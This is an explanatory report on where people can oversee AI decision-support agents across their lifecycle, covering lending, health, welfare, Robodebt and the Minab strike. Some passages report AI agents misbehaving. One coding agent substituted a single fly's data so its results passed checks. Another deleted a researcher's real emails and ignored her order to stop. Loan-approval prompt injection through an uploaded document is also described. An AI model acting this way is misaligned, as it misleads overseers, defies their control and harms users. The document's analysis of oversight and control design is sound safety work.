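# Human oversight points in the lifecycle of AI decision-support agents

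## What a decision-support agent is and what counts as human oversight

A decision-support agent is an AI system that collects information on a case, recommends a decision to a person or organisation, and may then carry out that decision with software tools. Such agents are used in medicine, public administration, defence and software development. Human oversight means people monitoring such a system and stepping in when it is about to cause harm or has already done so. The deployer, which is the organisation that puts the agent to use, can assign people to do this at many points in the system's life, from the first decision about the agent's purpose to updates years later.

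*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. A software agent perceives by reading documents and databases, and it acts through "tools", programs that let it fetch a record, fill in a form or send a payment. In guidance for government bodies, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency adds that an agent keeps track of its own state and pursues set goals within its permissions.

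A decision-support agent gathers facts itself and makes a recommendation to the person responsible for the decision. A classifier that outputs a score does much less. For example, a hospital program that reads a head scan and returns a probability of bleeding makes one calculation on the data someone gives it, and the radiologist does the rest. A chatbot answers questions, but the user usually has to supply the facts of the case and put the answer to use. Other agents act without advising anyone, such as a fleet of warehouse robots that plans its own routes and picks items. The same language model can fill several of these roles, depending on what the deployer connects it to and who receives its output.

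Some definitions add that a human must make the final decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, treats this as the defining property of decision support and gives such systems a low autonomy rating. It still puts them in its high-risk tier, because some of them read regulated medical or financial data. The requirement also doesn't ensure independent judgment, since a person can make the final decision and still follow the advice nearly every time. When police in Durham, England, began using a tool called HART in 2017 to rate suspects' risk of reoffending, officers kept the formal decision on custody. In practice they frequently followed the tool, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions. The briefing advises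 presuming that a decision is automated wherever staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations.

Deployers who use an agent also give up some control over how the work is done. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory where researchers test coding agents on ordinary lab work. In one test, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The lab's standard procedure is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly's data for the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the agent's figures fell within the permitted margin, and anyone checking only the output would have accepted them. An overseer therefore needs to see the agent's steps as well as its answer.

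### The five stages, with a loan example

Take an invented lender that offers personal loans of up to €20,000 and wants an agent to help with applications.

1. Defining the use case. Managers write down the intended use: existing customers only. The agent may approve loans under €3,000 by itself, recommends a decision on anything larger, and may never refuse anyone.
2. Connecting data. Engineers link the agent to the application form, the customer's account history and a credit bureau. They also let it write to the case file and instruct the payment system.
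3. Choosing a model. The lender compares models on old loans whose outcome it knows. It then runs a silent trial, in which the agent writes recommendations on live applications and the loan officers do not see them.
4. Giving advice. The agent goes into use and reports, say, "approve, 90% likely to repay". If its confidence is well calibrated, about nine in ten such borrowers will repay. It passes applications it cannot judge to an officer, a step known as escalation.
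5. Acting and learning. Once an officer agrees, the agent sends the contract and pays out the money. Repayments, defaults and the officers' overrides (the cases where they departed from the advice) later go into updates of the system.

Mistakes can occur at every stage, and many can't be detected at the next. For example, if the €3,000 limit is too high, an officer reading applications for €15,000 will never find out.

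### Oversight as a layer around the task

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight broadly enough to cover all five stages. In this framework, oversight is what people do deliberately to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular job to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. A colleague who happens to notice something odd doesn't count, because an organisation has to name its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a sign-off procedure that does neither fails even if staff follow it faithfully.

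The framework separates the task from its oversight. The task layer contains the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the overseers, their monitoring software if they have any, and their own rules and working time. User and overseer are roles, and one person can fill both. For example, a loan officer is a user when she reads the agent's advice to decide on a loan, and an overseer when she notices that the agent has misread a payslip, corrects the file and reports the fault.

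Gaube and colleagues further divide the oversight layer into at least three types. Real-time oversight stops or corrects single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight looks at many cases together and changes the system or the way people work with it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. Their example of an AI system that scores recorded job interviews shows why a company might want all three. Poor sound causes transcript errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. The hiring manager gets a warning about transcript errors and can ignore the score for that applicant. A technician with a dashboard of results can see whether a whole group's scores have shifted, which the manager can't. A compliance officer judges whether the shift is a fairness problem and can stop the scoring. Adding overseers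 does not always improve oversight, though. When the team documented this case in detail, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffused between two people who were both formally in charge.

Other writers define oversight more narrowly. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats performance monitoring and engineering decisions as separate jobs that an overseer may also hold. The EDPS briefing concentrates on the moment just before an output takes effect, as the point where a person can usually do most. That seems right for a single wrong loan decision. But a badly chosen limit or an out-of-date credit feed produces hundreds of wrong decisions, and someone reviewing them one at a time would struggle to find the cause.

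Gaube and colleagues rank three aims of oversight by difficulty. The easiest is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. This works only if the person knows enough about the situation to carry on safely. Error detection is harder, because the overseer has to find wrong outputs that look like all the others and decide whether to override them. The hardest is synergy, in which overseers correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would separately. At the lender, an officer who finishes an application the agent could not complete is doing handover. One who notices that a confident "approve" is based on somebody else's salary is detecting an error. Synergy would mean fewer bad decisions than the officers or the agent would make alone. But Wilson, Swana and colleagues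 (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a review of more than a hundred studies in which human-AI combinations did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone.

### In the loop and on the loop

Policies tend to describe overseers by their position relative to the decision loop. AI Forum New Zealand's *Define Human Oversight Points* describes a person "in the loop" as approving each decision before anyone acts on it, and a person "on the loop" as monitoring the system in real time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "in the loop", the older phrase, to several fields. In aviation, the human in the loop prevents accidents; in the debate on autonomous weapons, they authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, their answers serve as training data.

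The "loop" terms are used inconsistently. The EU expert group's 2019 ethics guidelines, as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, define "in the loop" as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which is looser than having to approve every decision. The Digital Transformation Agency classes periodic audits as "out of the loop", while Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, treat them as a form of being "on the loop".

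Baum and Laux draw the clearest distinction by asking what happens if the person does nothing. Someone in the loop is a gate, because the process produces no decision without their contribution. Someone on the loop is a switch, because the process runs by default and they can stop or redirect it. Suppose one lender pays out a loan only after an officer clicks "approve", and another pays after 24 hours unless an officer objects. The two screens may look nearly identical, but if both officers fall ill, the first lender pays nobody and the second pays everybody. A person acting as a switch may intervene live, review logs afterwards and change future behaviour, or set limits in advance, as the lender with the €3,000 rule did.

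From this, Baum and Laux conclude that oversight belongs on the loop, and that someone who must click "approve" on every case is part of the process and not an overseer merely because of the click. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) agrees, arguing that a gate passed routinely provides no oversight. This is convincing about routine clicks, but it does not show that approval steps are useless, and Baum and Laux do not claim they are. They accept that one person can be both gate and overseer, but warn that combining the roles invites conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking.

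Even with clear definitions, readers can't tell from the label what the person sees or can change. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, each with a different level of support. Advisers formally supervised the algorithm and had the authority to override it. But the EDPS briefing reports that they had excessive workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Oversight also depends on timing. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that if an agent takes an irreversible step before it asks, the person is only being notified and controls nothing. Mitchell and colleagues write that the human must be able to "independently see into the loop".

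### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues focus on the person. They argue that someone can reliably avert a risk only if four conditions hold: an action exists that would avert it, the person knows about both the risk and the action, they can carry out the action, and they want to do so.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. On a factory robot, this may require a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that staff can disregard the ranking. Sterz and colleagues call a broken stop button a pseudo-option. The external advisory group for the algorithm that set British exam grades in 2020 similarly had no power to change how the regulator applied it.

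Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, and what each possible intervention would lead to. Agents make this laborious. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Time matters as much as volume. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 exam answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every one and found the approach ineffective and frustrating.

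Self-control is the capacity to choose a course of action and follow through on it. Exhaustion or the job itself can remove that capacity. For example, if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering, the oversight fails through no fault of the person.

An overseer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. Malice can undermine these intentions, but incentives more commonly do. From 2016 to 2019, the Australian scheme Robodebt matched tax and welfare records to find overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices, but management set volume targets, and many employees processed the notices without proper review.

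Sterz and colleagues treat the effectiveness of oversight as a matter of degree and don't specify how much is enough in a given setting. Their conditions are more useful for identifying what is missing than for deciding whether oversight is sufficient.

### Four questions for each stage

Oversight at any one point in the lifecycle comes down to four practical questions: who oversees, what they see, what they can change, and whether they act before or after the effect. Describing who oversees takes more than a job title, because a person's self-control and intentions depend on their workload and on what their employer rewards. Baum and Laux judge timing by whether an intervention can still come before the output takes effect. An officer who reviews the day's approvals each evening acts in time if the money leaves the next morning, but too late if it left at noon.

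At the invented lender, the answers for a loan of €15,000 might look like this.

| Stage | Who oversees | What they see | What they can change | Before or after the effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | Head of lending | Draft rules and limits | Which loans the agent may decide | Before any loan |
| Data | Data manager | Sources and access rights | What the agent can read and write | Before any loan |
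| Model | Credit-risk analyst | Results of the silent trial | Whether the agent goes into use | Before any loan |
| Advice | Loan officer | One file, the advice and its confidence | The decision on that loan | Before payment |
| Action and learning | Credit-risk analyst | Defaults and overrides, month by month | Limits and model for future loans | After payment |

For a loan of €2,000, the loan officer in the table has no role. The agent approves and pays out the loan by itself, and the first person who could notice a mistake is the analyst, some months after the payment.

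## Defining the use case: what the agent may decide, and for whom

The invented lender pays out a €2,000 loan without human review because managers wrote that rule before engineers had connected anything. In writing it, the managers chose which decision to support (whether to lend to an applicant), what the model would predict in its place (such as whether the borrower will miss a payment within a year), and how much of the work the agent would do without a person. Organisations often make these three choices at once, under a heading like "automate small loans", but any one of them can be wrong while the other two are fine.

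People can easily overlook that a prediction has replaced a decision. Banks record missed payments but not whether a loan was a good idea. Some borrowers repay on time by running up debt elsewhere, and others miss a payment because they changed banks. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) uses "construct" for what an organisation cares about and "target" for the recorded variable that stands in for it. For COMPAS, a score that helps US courts decide whom to release before trial, the paper gives the construct as pretrial risk and the target as re-arrest within two years or failure to appear in court. Police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, so two people who behave identically can have different chances of re-arrest.

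### How much of the work to automate

Sheridan and Verplank's older scheme placed automation on a single ten-level scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) instead rate four functions separately (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each from fully manual to fully automatic. Their scheme rates the lender's rules as follows.

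| Function | Approving a loan under €3,000 | Approving a larger loan | Refusing any loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Analysing it | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Selecting a decision | Automatic | Agent recommends, officer decides | Officer decides |
| Carrying it out | Automatic | Agent pays once the officer agrees | Officer sends the letter |

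An officer decides on every large loan, as the policy requires, but this covers only one row of the table. The officer still works from facts the agent collected and a summary the agent wrote. If the agent leaves out a second mortgage, the officer is free to approve or refuse the loan but decides without knowing the applicant's full debts.

Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. They therefore judge a design mainly by its effects on the person: mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. Their secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the severity of a bad outcome. At the lender, officers who never see small loans may gradually forget what an ordinary application looks like, and they need that knowledge to spot an unusual one for €15,000.

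The scheme does not help with the choice of target. For example, a hospital can leave patient selection to a doctor but still give that doctor a score that measures the wrong thing.

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra help such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to find the patients likely to benefit most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used algorithm of this kind at a large academic hospital. They had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which is unusual for outsiders. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

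The program calculated each patient's score from the previous year's insurance claims, without using race. The hospital used two degrees of automation for the enrolment decision. The program automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent each patient's doctor background data and asked the doctor to consider enrolling the patient.

The researchers compared Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, and White patients had 3.8. The researchers then simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

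The program's target was the patient's total medical cost in the coming year. Write R for the score and Y for what happens later. The researchers' test for bias asks whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

that is, whether patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. When Y is cost, this roughly holds. Among the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. When Y is illness, it fails. Both results are possible because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to the way patients and doctors deal with each other, including lower trust. A model that predicts spending accurately has to reproduce that gap.

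A doctor reviewing one patient could not have seen this fault. The patient's file contains a medical history and, at most, a score that correctly forecasts cost. The fault is a difference between two averages, which appears only when someone sorts thousands of patients by score and compares how ill they are. The program also referred no one below the 55th percentile, so a sick person with a low score never came up for review.

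Obermeyer and colleagues also examined the results of the doctors' decisions. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrolment among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness within the same score bands would have given 26.9%. A central team would have missed the problem too if its dashboard compared scores with costs, because the costs matched.

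Changing the target did much more. The researchers trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, and compared the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. That share was 14.1% when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. A new target that combined health with cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

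### The case against predicting at all

Wang and colleagues think that many decisions about individuals should not rest on prediction at all, even with a better target. They use "predictive optimization" for systems that meet three criteria: machine learning produces the rule, the rule predicts a future outcome, and the organisation uses that prediction to make decisions about individuals. The lender's agent meets all three, but a program that looks for bleeding in a head scan does not, because it detects a present condition rather than predicting a future outcome. They identified 47 candidate systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and examined eight in detail, including COMPAS and ImpactPro, which they identify as the health program in Obermeyer's study.

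Their argument runs as follows.

1. Developers promise accuracy, fairness and efficiency, and the public has gone along with these systems because of those promises. Keeping them is therefore a minimum condition of legitimacy.
2. Seven weaknesses undermine the promises. Each comes from an ordinary step in building such a system, such as choosing a target or collecting training data.
3. Technical fixes cannot remove the weaknesses without giving up what made prediction attractive.
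4. All eight systems show at least partial evidence of all seven weaknesses.
5. A new system will therefore probably have them too. People should presume it illegitimate until whoever wants to deploy it has answered each objection.

Even when the target is well chosen, a correct forecast does not tell anyone what to do. A college may rightly predict that two students will drop out, but extra tuition won't help the one who is moving to another city. Training data may also come from a different population than the one the tool is used on. In some US jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the tool's training data, and courts detain too many people as a result. Social outcomes are also hard to predict by any method. A simple formula with two inputs predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137.

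The remaining objections concern fairness, appeals and gaming. When the outcome is more common in one group than another, no calibrated model can guarantee both groups the same rate of false alarms. Proper appeals need explanations and staff, which use up the promised savings. People also change their behavior to improve their scores. US transplant officials considered allocating kidneys by how many years each patient would probably gain, but patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have scored higher, which would have weakened the incentive for patients to look after their kidneys.

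The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Wang and colleagues do not strongly object to a travel agency predicting who wants a holiday. They demand more justification when the consequences are severe, when people can't go elsewhere, when a public body decides, or when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. They also accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. The alternatives they suggest include published priority categories and lotteries among everyone who meets a minimum standard. In the draft they called the approach "presumptively illegitimate", but in the 2024 journal version they write that it will "fail on its own terms".

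The third premise looks the weakest. Obermeyer and colleagues changed the target, kept the rest of the model, and removed most of the bias they had measured. Wang and colleagues can correctly reply that some mismatch always remains, but a small mismatch may be tolerable. They also treat some repairs, such as replacing a complex model with a simple one, as moving the system away from predictive optimization, which makes the premise partly true by definition. Support for the fourth premise is also uneven. For the life-insurance system in their sample, the evidence on all seven points is partial or circumstantial. They attribute such gaps partly to company secrecy, which is a fair reason to put the burden of proof on the companies.

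### Compared with whom?

The usual reply is that people already make these decisions badly, and that a model's 20% error rate looks less alarming when compared with a caseworker's. Wang and colleagues don't dispute that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased.

Some evidence favours using algorithms in consequential decisions. *The Benefits and Dangers of Decision Making by Algorithm* (Conversable Economist, 2025) quotes Cass Sunstein's summary of research on bail, which found that algorithms outperformed 90% of judges. The best 10% of judges outperformed the algorithms, apparently because they had private information and used it. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which some child protection staff had an algorithm's support when deciding which reports to investigate. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for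 child injuries by 21%. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan calculated very large social returns from algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (2024). They see this as a reason to develop more algorithms and evaluate them carefully, but not necessarily to deploy them.

Comparisons with judges are difficult, however. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues explain in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* that researchers see whether a defendant commits a crime only if the judge released the defendant. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) deals with these missing outcomes by using a randomised trial of a pretrial risk score. In that trial, replacing the judge with the score, or with a large language model of the time, would have produced worse classifications. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI in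 judicial decisions, finds that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

The reply is therefore effective against a blanket rejection of prediction, but less so against the demand for justification, because somebody still has to make the comparison and the deployer usually holds the data. The result also depends on the degree of automation. Grimon and Mills estimate that workers and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm deciding alone, so their trial is poor support for removing the workers.

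### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam tested both arguments unusually thoroughly. When someone applies for welfare there, a caseworker screens the application and can send it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model that would take over the first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of cases, and save €2.4 million a year.

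The city consulted its data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved the project. It also consulted the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, whose objections persuaded the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 the Participation Council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that screening everyone this way was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. City council members learned of the project in the month the pilot was due to start, when the city had already been working on it for years.

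Smart Check's target was whether an application was "investigation-worthy", which the model learned from 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes two problems with the labels. The city admitted that its labelling was open to subjective interpretation, and more than half of the training cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of people. Smart Check looked for errors in applications already submitted, so it is a borderline case of predicting the future, but the objections about targets and training data still apply.

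Officials also had to choose what fairness meant. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

| Wrongly flagged applicants, as a share of | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Those in the group with nothing to investigate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Those in the group whom the model flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the measures in the top two rows, while Dutch applicants fared worse by the one in the bottom row. The city chose the share of everyone in the group as its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then weighted training cases by nationality, and the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city also tested the caseworkers in the same way and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women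 and Dutch nationals.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off score could easily have reduced the number of flags, but finds the reversal harder to explain.

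According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. But Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which left the city with no human results from the same months to compare with the model's.

Project staff wanted about another year of testing, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

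The Smart Check pilot supports Wang and colleagues' argument, since an explainable model, bias tests and reweighting did not prevent the kinds of failures they describe. Smart Check also failed the test that their critics prefer, because it did not outperform the caseworkers. But the critics' point still applies to what happened next, because the city returned to a manual process that its own analysis had found biased. One pilot is not enough to show that no welfare model would work.

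Neither argument fully addresses the Participation Council's objection to the city's choice of which decision the algorithm would support. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply. The city could have used similar data and staff, and a mistake would have led to an unnecessary letter rather than an investigation.

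### What to put in writing

A written intended use should let someone outside the project check all three choices. Amsterdam published more than most cities do. Its *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register gives Smart Check's purpose and data sources, and describes how one employee would check each flag, another would investigate and a third would make the final decision. But the page lists no applicants whom the model must not assess, and no result that would end the pilot. For the lender, a fuller statement might contain the following.

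- The decision, the people affected and the users: personal loans of up to €20,000, for existing customers, with trained loan officers as the only users.
- The construct, the target and the known gap between them: a loan the customer can afford, no missed payment in 12 months, and the borrowers who keep up by borrowing elsewhere.
- The degree of automation for each of the four functions, as in the table above.
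- Exclusions: no self-employed applicants, because the old loans include too few of them, and no use of the score for marketing or overdraft limits.
- The comparison: how often the officers' own approvals default, with results for each group of customers, measured before the agent starts.
- The people consulted, what they objected to, and what the lender changed.
- Grounds for stopping: for example, the agent's loans default more often than the officers' over six months, or the agent passes many more good applications from women than from men to an officer. The statement names who can stop the agent and who takes over its work.

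Listing what the agent may do is safer than relying on exclusions alone, because cases nobody thought of then fall outside its scope. Utah, for example, lists the drugs for which an AI system may renew prescriptions. For systems that make predictions about people, Wang and colleagues offer 27 questions, which *AI cannot predict the future* recommends to developers as well as critics.

The grounds for stopping a project must be specific enough for its own staff to tell when they have been met. Otherwise, outsiders may have to make the decision, and make it late. In 2013, Sweden's social insurance agency introduced a model that scored benefit claimants and automatically triggered an investigation when the score was high. Computer Weekly reports that the agency used the model to check parents who had stayed home with sick children, and did not stop until the privacy regulator was inspecting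 it.

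## Connecting data: what the agent can read and what it can change

After the lender's managers write down the intended use, engineers connect the agent to the records and software it needs. The data manager oversees this stage and must answer four questions about every source.

- Are the data accurate? A payslip is accurate if the employer really paid that salary.
- Are they current? A genuine payslip from before the applicant lost her job is accurate but out of date.
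- Are they sufficient for this decision? A salary and a bank balance may be enough for a €200 overdraft, but a €15,000 loan also depends on debts at other banks.
- Are they permitted for this use? The lender may be allowed to scan card payments for fraud but not to judge credit by someone's pharmacy bills.

A source can pass any three of these tests and fail the fourth. The answers to the last two also depend on the decision, so nobody can certify a database once for every purpose. In Utah, for example, people have argued over health records in connection with AI prescription renewal.

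### How an agent reaches records and tools

Many agents reach outside systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in 2024. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes its main parts. A service such as a credit bureau runs an MCP server, a program that offers tools. The application running the agent, called the host, connects to one or more servers. At the lender, a loan application would go through these steps.

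1. The host sends each server a "tools/list" request. The server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language, and the inputs it needs.
2. The language model reads the list, picks a tool such as "get credit report", and fills in the customer's details.
3. The host sends this to the server as a "tools/call" request.
4. The server runs the tool and returns the result, which the host adds to the text the model is working from.
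5. The model picks another tool or writes its recommendation.

The model only produces requests, and other software carries them out. The deployer can therefore place a checking program, called a proxy, between the agent and the server. The proxy forwards each request, blocks it, or holds it until a person answers. Yan built a proxy that applies rules users write in advance.

A proxy gives firmer protection than an instruction to the model. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. A proxy with a rule against deletion could have blocked the delete requests whether or not the model followed its instructions.

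The proxy still needs information about what each tool does, and no central authority verifies the tools' descriptions. Yan had a language model label tools by their consequences, such as spending, sending or deleting, and tested it on 100 tools that deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes ones. The model's labels matched human labels on the main action for 90% of the tools, but on the full set of actions for only 69%. The human labellers read the same descriptions, so the test can't measure how often a description is false. The labels also ignore the details of each request, so a payment of €20 and one of €20,000 would get the same label.

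A deployer can add a second check inside the target system. If the agent's account with the payment system cannot pay out more than €3,000 without an officer's approval, a mislabelled tool does much less damage.

### Separate rights to read and to write

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may access, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only data access.

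If the agent reads the wrong customer's account, the loan officer may still catch the mistake before any money moves. But if it overwrites the account, everyone who later opens the record gets the wrong figure, including the agent.

An agent that can both read and change data brings a further risk. A loan applicant could hide an instruction to approve the loan in an uploaded document, a trick known as prompt injection. An agent with read access alone might then give bad advice, but one that can also make payments might send the money. Darapaneni and colleagues list "a poisoned document that becomes an action" among the failures that spread through such systems.

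Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends giving the agent only the rights its task requires, known as least-privilege access, and ensuring that staff can audit and roll back its actions. The lender's data manager might grant the following access.

| System | Read | Write |
|---|---|---|
| Application form | Yes, with attachments | No |
| Account history | This applicant, past 12 months | No |
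| Credit bureau | One report per application | No |
| Case file | Yes | Can add dated notes, cannot edit or delete |
| Payment system | No | Can pay approved loans; above €3,000 only after an officer agrees |

### How data faults travel

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do with bad data, but they don't improve the data. *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), a study by Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google that predates today's agents, draws on interviews with 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes uses such as health and credit. The paper uses "data cascades" for compounding harms that begin with a data problem and surface much later. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% two or more. One team used clean images to train a model to detect eye disease, and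 the model failed in use when there were specks of dust on the images.

These figures come from interviewees' accounts, not a random sample of projects, and most of the problems arose while teams were gathering training data. An agent, however, reads live records for each case, so a wrong entry can affect its advice the same day without any training.

There is less evidence on data faults in deployed agents, and it comes mainly from small tests and single incidents. For example, one coding agent had the right records but used a single fruit fly's data for a whole group. Two government cases show the consequences on a larger scale, although neither is a clear example of an AI agent. Robodebt followed fixed rules, and people still dispute AI's role in the strike on Minab.

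### Robodebt: accurate data that could not answer the question

Australia's Robodebt scheme was rule-based automation with no learned model. It compared the earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with those their employers had reported to the tax office. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax figures usually covered a whole year. When the two records did not match and the person did not supply payslips, the system spread the annual figure evenly over the fortnights.

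A hypothetical man works for half the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims no benefit. He then loses his job and receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar he earns above A$100 a fortnight. He earns 13 × 2,000 = A$26,000 for the year, which the system divides by 26 fortnights to get A$1,000 a fortnight.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
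|---|---|---|
| Real income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit he received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Income after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due on the averaged income | None claimed | A$50 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

The A$50 comes from 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100). Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment reaches A$5,850, although he owes nothing. Averaging would have done no harm if he had earned the same amount every fortnight, but many people who claim benefits have irregular work.

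Before Robodebt, a compliance officer who found a mismatch would normally investigate it, and could require an employer to hand over payroll records. The scheme removed that investigation and left recipients to prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. Employees reviewing the debt notices would have had to investigate the mismatch themselves to find the error.

In November 2019, the government conceded in a case brought by Deanna Amato that a debt based on averaging was not valid. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class-action settlement in 2021 and put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people.

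The tax figures could be accurate and still be insufficient for a decision about single fortnights, because many patterns of work produce the same annual total. No model, however sophisticated, could have recovered the actual pattern from that total alone.

### Minab: a disputed case of stale data

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Iranian authorities have given higher figures.

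The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that officers at US Central Command created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a more detailed Los Angeles Times account, in which an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the information never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database.

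*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that the changes were visible in satellite images, which showed walls and separate entrances between the school and the base, along with a playground and sports markings. The school also had a website, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

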